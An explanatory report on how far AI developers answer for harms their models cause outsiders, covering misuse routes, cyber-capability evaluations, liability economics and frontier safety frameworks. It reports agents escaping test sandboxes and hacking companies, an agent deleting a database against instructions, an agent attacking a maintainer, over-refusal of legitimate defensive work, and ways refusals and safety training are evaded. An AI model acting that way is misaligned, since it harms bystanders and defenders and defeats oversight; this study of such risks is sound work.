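# Developer responsibility for the external effects of increasingly capable AI models

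## How a model harms people outside the laboratory

In debates about AI safety, a developer is the laboratory that trains a model and decides how to test, secure and release it. Many of the people a model can hurt have no dealings with its developer. For example, a hospital may lose its records to a criminal who had a model's help, even if neither the hospital nor its patients have ever had an account with the developer. Economists call such costs externalities, and the UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) applied the word to the laboratories that build the most capable, or "frontier", models. Here, an external effect is a harm or cost that falls on someone who is neither the developer nor one of its customers. How much responsibility for preventing it falls to the developer, and how much to the people who run the systems at risk, depends first on what each controls.

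### The parties

The developer has the most control over a model. It picks the training data, trains the model to refuse certain requests, runs the filters that detect misuse, and decides who gets an account. It also holds the weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model; anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts safeguards (measures that lower the chance or size of harm) into five groups. Four act on the model or on access to it, by limiting what it knows, shaping how it behaves, detecting and blocking misuse, and restricting who can use which abilities. The other group consists of information and tools that the developer gives people to protect themselves.

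A deployer is a business or person that builds the model into a product or runs it for its own purposes. It writes the standing instructions and grants the permissions, which matter a great deal when the model works as an agent, a system that plans and carries out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. The user supplies the requests. A test contractor is an outside firm that tests a model's dangerous abilities for the developer, often before release. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes three sets of offensive hacking tests that the firm ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges in one set, where an earlier OpenAI model had solved 34. A contractor may control some of the computers, network limits and accounts that make up the test environment.

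A model can harm both defenders and bystanders. Defenders, such as volunteers who maintain free software, company security teams and health authorities, protect systems or populations that a model could harm. They control how exposed a system is and how fast it is repaired. Bystanders, such as hospital patients, have no useful control and may not know that the model exists.

One organisation can fill several of these roles. A laboratory whose engineers let its newest model write code on the company network is developer, deployer and user at once, with no outside business between the model and any harm it causes. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a committee of mostly Chinese companies and institutes with some foreign members, proposes that responsibility follow each party's actual control, access to information and ability to respond. This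 is a sensible starting point, but control can shift between parties, and the four main routes to outside harm differ mostly in who has control at the critical moment.

### Four routes to harm

**Misuse through the developer's own service.** Misuse is harm that a person causes by deliberately directing a model to a harmful end. Suppose that a thief opens an ordinary account and asks a model to map a payroll company's servers, explain an error message and tidy up a script. A system administrator could make any one of these requests, but together they help the thief break in. The developer has more ways to respond to this kind of harm than to any other, because the whole conversation passes through its computers and it can refuse, investigate or close the account. But according to the Frontier Model Forum, models that refuse a harmful request may still comply when someone rephrases it or breaks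 it into steps. Attacks carried out with some help from AI have already hit large institutions. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent ones on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, though it does not name the models involved.

**Misuse of stolen or openly released weights.** Now suppose that a gang downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, retrains it until it stops refusing, and turns it on a regional hospital from rented computers. The developer's filters never see the traffic, and there is no account to close. The retraining need not be laborious, since research that the Frontier Model Forum summarises found that a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo a model's safety training. Theft leads to the same place without the developer's consent. For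 both cases the UK government drew the conclusion that the precautions have to come early: a developer cannot recall an open model, and merely possessing some models may be dangerous if the laboratory cannot keep the weights safe. (It also thought that the benefits of open models to researchers, safety researchers among them, could in some cases outweigh the added risk.)

**Uninstructed action during training, testing or internal use.** An uninstructed action is a significant act that an agent takes without direction from its operator or an attacker. For example, a developer might test an agent by asking it to fetch a file from a mock company's server. The network is meant to be sealed, but an engineer has left one outbound connection open. The agent doesn't find the file on the mock server, so it follows the open connection and breaks into a real company whose systems fit the description.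 The developer is the operator in this case, and nobody intended any harm.

Agents in ordinary products have also acted against users' instructions. The World Internet Conference cites a July 2025 case in which an agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live database after the user asked it to pause code changes. That company was a customer and knew whom to contact, whereas the company in the imagined test has no contract with the laboratory and may see only an intruder it cannot identify.

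**A model can find software flaws faster than people can repair them.** Suppose a well-meaning developer runs its model over a free image-handling library that thousands of products contain, and the model finds 400 flaws in a weekend. The library's two volunteer maintainers can repair five a week, so the repairs will take 80 weeks. During that time, anyone with a comparable model could find and exploit the flaws that remain. The list of unrepaired flaws would also be worth stealing. All of this can happen without any safeguard on the model failing, because repairs depend on the maintainers' time, which the developer can use up but does not control.

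### Why evaluators switch the safeguards off

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests how far a model could help with serious harm or carry it out. Evaluators often switch off some of the safeguards first. If a model refuses to attack a server, the test has measured its refusal training but not how well it could attack if someone got around that training. The UK government made this argument in 2023, when it listed giving outside evaluators a version of the model without its safety measures as a good practice. Users of the public service may get around those measures, and people who hold leaked, stolen or published weights may remove them. For the same reason, the government wanted evaluators to be able to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples.

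Developers also need to test a model without safeguards to learn which dangerous abilities the safeguards must contain. In the two-stage procedure that the Frontier Model Forum describes, a company first tests whether the unguarded model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that the company set in advance. If it has, the company adds safeguards, tests how well they work, and judges whether the residual risk, the expected harm that remains, is acceptable.

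The most dangerous configuration of a model runs before the public has access to any version of it. In a hacking evaluation, staff or contractors may take a new model with its cyber safeguards off, give it attack tools and a large computing budget, and tell it to break into a system. Customers should never get that combination. Filters and account checks are meant to stop customers from misusing a model, so they don't protect bystanders at this stage. That protection has to come from the test environment and whoever is monitoring it.

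Even careful people make mistakes in test environments. In the autumn of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested two OpenAI models on a simulated company network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration error gave both models more initial access to the internal systems than the researchers intended. The error opened a way further into the simulation, not out of it, and AISI kept the internet off throughout. If the internet had been on and the error had been of another kind, the exercise would have looked rather like the imagined one above.

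GPT-6 Astra also shows how long the period before release can last. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber ability in the unreleased model. It confirmed that rating on 1 September and released the model two days later, so for nearly four weeks it was developing and testing a model it suspected of such ability. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model received the rating because, given suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to break in through them without human direction. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI accepts that a model at this level needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

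### What greater capability changes

All four routes exist for weak models too, but weak models can do little harm through them. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes AISI as saying in April 2026 that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. If an agent that weak had accidentally been let out of its test environment, the first access control it met would probably have stopped it.

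AISI tracks growth in AI cyber capability with a "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives two estimates of the horizon's doubling time: 8 months as of November 2025, and 4.7 months as of February 2026. These rates would multiply the horizon by a little under three and nearly six in a year, respectively. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but AISI did not conclude whether they had started a faster trend or were a one-off jump. The estimates are uncertain because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on those six. AISI also capped the computing that a model could use on each task at a level AISI considers low, so the results understate what the models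 can do.

AISI notes in the same post that a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved further along in training) finished a simulated attack that no model had finished before. Capability can therefore jump without a new release, and a developer that tests only on launch day may miss the jump.

The newest result comes from the exercise with the configuration error. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Zero Energy, the harder successor to that simulation, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved it in every completed run (23 in all, by Mathur's count), while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost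 $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

During the test, the cyber safeguards were off, no human defenders were on duty, and some standard Windows protections were disabled for technical reasons. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-defence agency, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also thought the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. Help Net Security adds his view that the newest models could possibly, "perhaps likely", compromise some share of British company networks on their own. The safest reading is that good defenders still have a chance of stopping such attacks, but that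 many networks don't have them.

The result matters to developers as much for testing as for release. An agent that can break into a network through vulnerabilities that nobody planted may also be able to escape a test environment the same way, so the fact that a sandbox contained last year's model is weak evidence that it will contain this year's.

A developer's safeguards on its own service can limit harm only until open-weight models reach similar capabilities. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber performance of closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Haigh, using a figure of four to six months, expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. His forecast assumes the gap will hold, and AISI cautioned that its finding does not predict whether open models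 will repeat the latest jumps. If he is roughly right, restricting access to a frontier model gives defenders months to prepare. He advises them, among other things, to repair flaws within hours instead of days.

### How the question arose

In October 2023, ahead of an international summit on AI safety, the UK government published a catalogue of safety practices that included "responsible capability scaling", the idea that precautions should grow with capability. Under it, a laboratory would assess risks before developing or releasing a model, set thresholds in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each one, and prepare to pause if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. The practices were optional, and each laboratory judged which ones applied to it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta have all published frameworks that tie safeguards to capability, and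 some American states have since passed laws on frontier models. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts how, in the summer of 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. After that summer, many legislators no longer wanted to leave the choice of precautions to the laboratories, and they had to consider what a developer owes, to whom, and who checks, which the catalogue had not had to address. By early December, three bills in Congress proposed a federal regulator with power to block dangerous models, and none of the three would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

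## Dividing responsibility between developers and defenders

More than one party can usually prevent the same harm. When a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's network, the developer might have prevented it by noticing the misuse and closing the account, and the hospital might have prevented it by fixing the security flaw the criminal used. Requiring both precautions costs more than requiring one, and the second may not reduce harm enough to justify the expense. Lawyers and economists developed tests for making this choice in ordinary accident cases long before AI, and people who argue about AI developers' responsibility mostly borrow those tests.

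### Who should take a precaution

Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, argued in 1970 that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. On this view, whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost should take the precaution. Lawyers call this party the "cheapest cost avoider" or "least cost avoider". If a developer can block an attack technique by changing one filter, and the alternative is for 10,000 companies to reconfigure their servers, the developer should change the filter. The cost has to include everything that people give up, so a filter that takes an engineer a day to write still has a high cost if it stops thousands of honest customers from working.

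Knowledge also matters, because people can't take precautions against a danger they don't know about. The developer learns what a new model can do from its own tests, often weeks before anyone else. But a hospital knows, or should know, which of its servers still run ten-year-old software, and the developer doesn't. Assigning responsibility by knowledge therefore tends to make the developer responsible for giving warning and the defender responsible for making repairs.

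Many people also think that whoever profits from a risky activity should bear its costs, partly for fairness and partly for an economic reason. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) distinguishes two decisions that liability can influence: whether to engage in an activity, such as driving, and how much care to take, such as how fast to drive. A developer that never pays for harm to others might build good filters and still release too many dangerous models, because it doesn't consider that harm when deciding whether to release them.

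Ability to pay also matters. A company can't lose more than it owns, so a laboratory worth $20 billion would lose the same amount in a $20 billion disaster as in a $200 billion one. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) argues that the threat of damages therefore can't give a company enough financial reason to prevent harms larger than its own worth, and that regulators should require precautions in advance. For smaller harms, ability to pay favours putting the cost on a large developer rather than on, say, a volunteer who maintains free software.

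These tests can pick out different parties. A small hospital may be the cheapest avoider of an attack on its own network but have no money to act. The developer or the government could then pay for repairs that the hospital carries out.

### The Hand formula

In 1944 a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. Three years later a federal appeals judge, Learned Hand, had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept someone on board. He compared the burden of the precaution, B, with the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L. On his test, failing to take a precaution is negligent if

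B < P × L

A precaution is worth at most the expected loss it prevents. If a hospital has a one-in-ten chance each year of a data theft that would cost $30m, its expected loss is $3m a year. A precaution that removed the risk entirely would be worth up to $3m a year, and one that halved it would be worth up to $1.5m. Hand's formula has applied to victims' precautions from the start, because the owner in his case had lost its own barge.

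Applying it gets harder when both sides can take care, which Shavell calls a bilateral accident. Let x be what the developer spends on precautions, y what defenders spend, and p(x, y) the probability of harm, which falls as either of them spends more. The aim is to minimise

x + y + p(x, y) × L

Developers and defenders should each keep spending on precautions until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss, given what the other side is doing. A precaution worth taking on its own may not be worth taking once the other side has acted.

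### A worked example

Suppose attackers using a certain model would cause a group of hospitals an expected loss of $10m a year. The developer could add a safeguard that costs $2m a year and removes 60% of the loss. The hospitals could harden their systems for $5m a year, which removes 70%. Suppose also that the effects multiply, so that 12% of the loss (40% × 30%) remains with both precautions. These figures are invented. The table shows the total annual cost in millions of dollars, which is spending on precautions plus the remaining loss.

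| Who acts | Loss of $10m | Loss of $10m, safeguard half as effective | Loss of $50m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Developer alone | 2 + 4 = **6** | 2 + 7 = 9 | 2 + 20 = 22 |
| Defenders alone | 5 + 3 = 8 | 5 + 3 = **8** | 5 + 15 = 20 |
| Both | 7 + 1.2 = 8.2 | 7 + 2.1 = 9.1 | 7 + 6 = **13** |

With a loss of $10m, it is cheapest for the developer to act alone. Hardening would pass Hand's test if assessed on its own, since it costs $5m and prevents $7m of loss. But once the developer's safeguard is in place, only $4m of loss remains, and hardening would prevent $2.8m of that. A regulator who assessed each precaution separately would require both and waste $2.2m a year.

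Now suppose that half of the attackers the developer would have stopped switch to rival models with weaker safeguards. The safeguard still costs $2m but now removes only 30% of the loss, so the cheapest option is for defenders to act alone. This is roughly what people mean when they say that safeguards on one company's model are pointless.

If the original loss rises to $50m, perhaps because the model has become more capable, both the developer and the defenders should act. Both should act once the expected loss reaches about $18m, or about $22m if rival models have halved the safeguard's effect. The availability of rival models can therefore excuse a developer from a precaution when the possible harm is small, but this excuse weakens as the harm grows. So does the defenders' excuse that the developer has already acted.

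How far this applies to real models depends on several assumptions. The weakest is probably that the effects multiply, meaning that hardening stops 70% of the attacks that get past the safeguard, just as it stops 70% of attacks in general. If both precautions stop the same amateurs and neither stops professionals, together they may stop no more than 70% of attacks. At a loss of $50m, using both would then cost $22m, and it would be cheaper for defenders to act alone.

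The example also treats the two costs as separate, but a developer's safeguard can raise the cost of defence if the model refuses to help the hospital's own security staff. *A Neglected Interdependency in Liability Theory* extends the standard economic model to cases like this, where one party's care changes the other's cost of taking care. When only the injurer's care affects the victim's costs, most of the standard results still hold. In the $50m case, refusals would have to add more than $7m a year to the cost of hardening before it made sense to drop the safeguard.

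A bigger practical problem is that nobody knows the percentages. The calculation also adds everyone's costs together, so it doesn't show who pays. In the cheapest arrangement at $10m, the hospitals and their patients still lose $4m a year.

### The case for leaving it to defenders

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model. Their main example, in the 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property* (published in AI as Normal Technology), is phishing, the use of fraudulent emails to steal passwords or money. A phishing email may say only that a deadline is close and that the reader should click on a link. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. The only way to guarantee that a model never writes phishing emails would be to make it refuse to write emails at all. Email scanners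 and lists of malicious web addresses work better because they act where the attack arrives, regardless of who or what wrote the message.

They make the same point about biology, where most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would concern ordinary laboratory work, and about disinformation, where someone can ask a model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context afterwards. In terms of the worked example, they think safeguards in the model prevent little of the loss and block a lot of honest work.

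Narayanan and Kapoor still give developers some responsibility. They want models to refuse to produce material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as child sexual abuse imagery. They also think it is much easier to monitor accounts than to judge single requests, because an investigator can look at hundreds of requests together and sometimes at the attack that followed. Citing the least-cost-avoider principle, they propose that anyone who hosts a model should have to monitor and report misuse. They also think developers morally should bear some of the cost of the bad uses of AI, since developers profit from the good ones, but they saw no legal tool for requiring this.

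The argument that a model lacks the context to recognise misuse seems weaker for agents than for the chatbots of 2024. A model that writes a single email processes only that email, but an agent that carries out a whole break-in scans the servers, tries the stolen passwords and copies the files, so the developer's computers handle much of the context that used to be missing. However, a company that hires someone to test its defences wants those same steps, and the steps alone don't show whether the company agreed to them. The developer may be able to find out by checking who the customer is.

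Wojciech Zaremba of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit attached to OpenAI, makes another argument for defenders in *Resilience in the age of AI*. He defines "AI resilience" as the work across society that reduces AI's risks so that people can enjoy its benefits. He compares this work to how cities learned to live with fire through hydrants, fire-resistant materials, building codes and professional fire departments, and to how insulated wires, circuit breakers, electrical codes and independent testing made electricity safe. According to Zaremba, the early OpenAI team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving the technical problem of making models do what people intend, but it now considers this only one part of the task.

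The history supports sharing the work between developers and defenders more than it supports leaving it to defenders. Insulation is a precaution built into the product, and Underwriters Laboratories, one of Zaremba's examples, tests the products that manufacturers sell. Road safety developed in a similar way. The AI company Imbue recounts in a short history of car safety that American road deaths more than tripled between 1915 and 1925, and that governments responded with driver education, traffic laws and signals. Seat belts and padded dashboards entered the federal standard only in the 1960s. If society had decades to adapt to AI, it might be reasonable to follow the same order, leaving developers until later. But Zaremba says that the protections must come within years, and the short lag of open models behind closed ones suggests that even this is too slow for some risks.

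OpenAI stands to gain from the idea that the rest of society should adapt to its products, but its foundation is paying for some of that adaptation. Zaremba reports that the foundation is finalising more than $130m in resilience grants, and its cybersecurity work will concentrate on organisations that can't afford to protect themselves.

The security industry complains more specifically that developers' safeguards hinder its work. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* gives an example from July 2026, when an OpenAI model under test escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, but the model refused. Switching to an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, delayed the company's response. Talos points out that working with such models is Hugging Face's business and that most victims couldn't have switched so quickly. Talos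 is the research arm of a company that sells security products, and it wants security teams to control their own safeguards. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* reports similar problems among researchers who study attacks.

Some data support the complaint. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 exchanges from an American competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. The refusal rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for the open-weight Llama 3.3. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained a word such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. They also refused 43.8% of requests for help with hardening a system, which is the precaution that the hospitals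 in the worked example have to take.

Telling the models that the work was authorised made them refuse more often. They refused 21.8% of requests that included such a statement and 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers removed the statements from those requests and tried again, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. They suspect that the models had learned to treat claims of permission as a trick, since attackers make them too.

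These results are good evidence that refusals hampered defenders, at least with models from 2024, although the count includes vague answers as well as outright refusals, so the students sometimes got a little help. But Campbell and colleagues didn't measure attackers, so they can't show that refusals hamper defenders more than attackers. Whether they do depends on how many attackers have an equally good model without safeguards. In IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats*, the security specialist Jeff Crume accepts that responsible developers will install safeguards and others won't, yet the article still recommends that security teams prioritize safeguards. The refusal figures seem to support better-aimed safeguards, especially ones that can check a defender's identity outside the conversation, more than they support having no safeguards.

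### What defenders cannot do

Defenders can't prepare for an ability they don't know about. Until OpenAI announced its suspicions about GPT-6 Astra, no hospital could have learned of them, however much it spent on security. Narayanan and Kapoor want testers to concentrate on giving early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They worried that developers would prefer not to look for dangerous abilities, because a developer that
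finds its model can run a serious attack, and can't prevent misuse, has to admit this when it releases the model. OpenAI looked and announced what it suspected, so this incentive doesn't always prevent disclosure, but defenders still depended on the company's choice to disclose.

The developer has another advantage because it acts first. Shavell's *Torts in Which Victim and Injurer Act Sequentially* studies accidents in which one party acts and the other responds, so the first can anticipate the response. If a developer knows that hospitals will rush to protect themselves after a careless release, it can save the cost of a safeguard and let them spend the money. Shavell's main result is that liability rules produce the right care on both sides if they lead the second party to take proper care when, and only when, the first has done so. Hospitals can't reasonably respond to a careless release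 by neglecting their own security, because their patients would suffer. This is a reason to require the developer's precautions directly instead of relying on the threat of lawsuits.

Many defenders also lack the money or time to make a repair, even when the Hand formula shows that it is worth making, and some people who maintain widely used software are unpaid. Sometimes they have no sensible precaution to take. Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* describes how Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Python charting library Matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an AI agent. The agent then researched him and published a post attacking him personally. The person responsible for the agent later told him, anonymously, that it had acted on its own with little oversight. It is hard to think of anything Shambaugh should have done differently.

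People can blame the person closest to a harm even when someone further away had more control. *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025) argues that moral criticism of individuals who use AI draws attention away from corporations and governments, and compares it with criticism of climate activists for using plastic bottles. The paper is about users, but a hospital that was two days late with a repair could easily attract the same sort of criticism. A Wharton survey of more than 1,000 business leaders found a similar pattern inside companies. About a quarter held the employee using an AI agent responsible for a serious mistake, another quarter chose the employee's manager, and a similar share chose the company's risk team, while only about 10% chose the AI vendor (Entrepreneur, *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious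 Mistake?*). The respondents may have been right about ordinary business errors, such as a wrong price, where the employee wrote the instructions.

When the harm starts inside a laboratory, there is no such employee or customer. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues imagined researchers who ask a model to create a computer worm to measure the model's abilities. The worm escapes through a flaw in the test environment and damages millions of machines. Their owners could have reduced the damage by keeping their software up to date, so they still have a part in prevention. But they had no warning and no dealings with the laboratory, and the laboratory could have kept the test machines off any outside network. The developer should take the main precaution because it can do so at lower cost, knows more about the risk and profits from the work.

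### Tracing the human choices behind a harm

So far the question has been who should take care in advance. Another question is who is answerable after something has gone wrong. In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Eva Buddeberg (2026) distinguishes between liability for one's actions, a duty of care for a task, and an obligation to justify what one does. She finds that the debate about AI has concentrated on liability and, to some extent, on justification.

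Martin Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, has proposed a way to work out who is answerable that doesn't depend on whether a machine can have intentions of its own. His PNAS article *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) divides the making and use of an AI system into five layers of human choice, from deciding what training should reward and picking the data to noticing, or failing to notice, that the system is doing damage. The table lists these layers and applies them to the payroll thief described earlier and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

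| Layer | What people choose | Payroll theft | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | What training rewards | Developer | Developer |
| Training | Data, design and feedback | Developer | Developer |
| Deployment | Audience, permissions and safeguards | Developer, through its own service | Developer, in its test environment |
| Use | The particular request | Thief | Developer, through its evaluators |
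| Continuing care | Watching for harm and correcting it | Developer, by monitoring accounts | Developer, by monitoring the test |

At each layer Hilbert asks whether the choice belongs to a given party, whether it caused a foreseeable harm, and what share of responsibility follows. The more specifically someone intended the result, the larger the share. He compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides. The manufacturer chooses the die's shape, though not how each roll lands, so he argues it should answer for the risks of that shape that it knew or should have known about. This is a reply to the companies' warning, reported in McCabe's *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?*, that unpredictable models make responsibility harder to assign. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* adds that the method won't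 produce precise percentages of fault.

In the payroll case, the thief bears the largest share of responsibility because the theft was intentional. The developer's share depends on what it could reasonably have prevented. Hilbert would ask whether the user got around reasonable safeguards, but this thief didn't need to, because each request looked like ordinary office work. A better test is whether monitoring the whole account would have connected the requests. If it would have, and the developer didn't do it, the developer bears some responsibility at the layers of deployment and continuing care.

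The payroll company, which may have ignored a repair for six months, doesn't appear in the table. Hilbert's layers cover everyone who shaped or used the system but leave out those who could have stopped the attack from succeeding. Hilbert could account for their carelessness only at the last step, when he divides responsibility by the ordinary legal rules for comparing fault. So the framework is better at dividing responsibility among developers, deployers and users than between any of them and defenders, where the cost tests are still necessary.

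The Hugging Face case is simpler, because the developer made the choices at all five layers. By Hilbert's account, the agent ran with its safety classifiers off and used stolen credentials to get in, apparently to score higher on its test. Investigators recovered about 17,600 of its actions over four and a half days. Nobody told it to attack the company, but Hilbert thinks this doesn't excuse the developer, because the agent was pursuing a goal that people had given it. He thinks unexpected behaviour in pursuit of such a goal deepens their responsibility for setting it. Whether the developer could have foreseen the harm is still an open question, though the imaginary worm of 2024 suggests that people outside the laboratories had already thought of something similar.

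Other researchers have similarly concluded that an agent's goals come from people. RBC-Ukraine's *Хто винен у помилках ШІ* reports on a paper in a Royal Society journal that sets out six criteria for responsible autonomy and applies them to two AI security incidents of 2026. The systems failed at least three of the criteria. People had set the systems' goals and rules and could change or cancel them.

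Even so, intention does less work in Hilbert's argument than his title implies. He holds that in every existing AI system an unbroken chain of human choices leads to the output. If that is true of every output, finding such a chain can't separate a careful developer from a careless one. Foreseeability and the availability of a safer alternative have to do it, and these are close to what Hand was weighing in the case of the barge. Hilbert is also unclear about continuing care. His own table gives that layer to users and operators, while elsewhere he writes of a company's obligation to monitor its agents after deployment. For developers this matters a good deal, because much of what they can do about misuse comes after release. (He discloses that he has given expert testimony in litigation over social media algorithms and AI.)

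Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a rougher method, suggested by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. They would classify AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held to account for them, much as medieval English law classified animals. A city's error-prone advice chatbot is like a small pet dog, whose owner pays for the little damage it does. An AI system that ranks emergency patients is more like a pit bull and needs closer regulation. An open-weight model that thousands of people have copied and modified is like a fox, which has no owner but is mostly tolerable.

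Medieval communities killed wolves, which were dangerous and had no owner. Nobody can eliminate a dangerous open-weight model once copies have spread.

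## Setting safeguards that rise with capability

A developer has to settle its main precautions before copies of a dangerous model can spread, because nobody can recall them afterward. Most large developers now publish a framework explaining how they will do this. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with such a framework, nine of which set capability thresholds.

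### From a route to harm to a decision

A developer begins by describing a route to harm and looking for the step where a model would make the difference. Suppose many gangs want to extort money from hospitals, but most can only steal a password and can't use it to take control of the whole network. A model that could do the rest would remove that obstacle, so the threshold should be the ability to take over a typical hospital network from one ordinary account. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines thresholds in roughly this way, as the smallest set of abilities a model needs to cause severe harm by a foreseeable path.

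The developer then tests whether the model has the ability. It should give the model the tools and computing power that a determined attacker would, or the test will understate the danger. The developer also needs a safety margin, because models improve between tests. Google DeepMind sets a lower "alert threshold" so that it knows when a model may reach the actual threshold before the next full assessment. Anthropic used to require a sixfold safety buffer. It dropped the figure in 2024 because, according to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

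If the model has crossed the threshold, the developer chooses safeguards and tests them. No single safeguard is reliable. For example, a developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that a model may work out dangerous methods from harmless material, and that removing everything about hacking would make the model much less useful to defenders. Companies therefore use several safeguards at once. They test each one separately to find weaknesses, then test them all together, because safeguards that work alone can fail in combination.

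### Estimating residual risk

When the danger is misuse, the developer can estimate the harm that remains as

residual risk = attempts × share that get past the safeguards × chance of success × harm

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to use a model against hospitals, and each successful attack costs $10m. The developer then replaces the model with a more capable one. (These figures are invented.)

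| | Attempts | Share that get past | Chance of success | Successful attacks | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1,000 | 10% | 1% | 1 | $10m |
| New model, same safeguards | 1,000 | 10% | 5% | 5 | $50m |
| New model, stronger safeguards | 1,000 | 2% | 5% | 1 | $10m |

The new model raises the chance of success from 1% to 5%, so the share of attempts that get through has to fall from 10% to 2% to keep the risk the same. Safeguards that used to stop 90% of attempts now have to stop 98%. If the better model also attracts more criminals and attempts double, the safeguards have to stop 99%.

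An evaluation could easily get the 5% in this formula wrong by averaging over all attackers, because those who get past the safeguards are probably more skilled than average. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 attempts come from professionals, who succeed 30% of the time, and the rest come from amateurs, who succeed about 2% of the time. The average is still about 5%. But if all 20 attempts that get through come from professionals, the hospitals should expect six successful attacks instead of one.

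The terms also change meaning when an agent acts without instructions. "Attempts" are then the times the agent tries to reach an outside system, and the safeguards are mostly the limits of the test environment.

Keeping risk at its old level may be the wrong aim, because that level may have been too high or the new model's benefits may justify accepting more risk. Somebody has to judge this. For a model at one of its critical levels, Google DeepMind wants a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that such a document no longer shows that the decision makers understand the risk. Decision makers may have little time to examine it, and an argument written by AI can look coherent even if nobody in the company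 understands it. Barrett and colleagues want decision makers to show that they can explain the argument, make predictions from it and revise it. They designed tests of this for an imaginary robotics company but haven't yet tried them on anyone.

### Three companies' frameworks

The table compares the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework and OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its rules.

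| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Thresholds** | Help with known chemical or biological weapons; help with novel ones; possible sabotage by AI systems in sensitive roles; automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels for biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement | Critical levels for weapons of mass destruction, hacking, manipulation and AI research; lower "tracked" levels for weapons and for stealth |
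| **Safeguards** | Current protections or better against weapons misuse; public goals, which Anthropic doesn't treat as firm promises, for further improvements | At High, safeguards before release and security controls during development; at Critical, safeguards during development too | Whatever brings residual risk to "an acceptable level", plus a recommended level of security for the weights |
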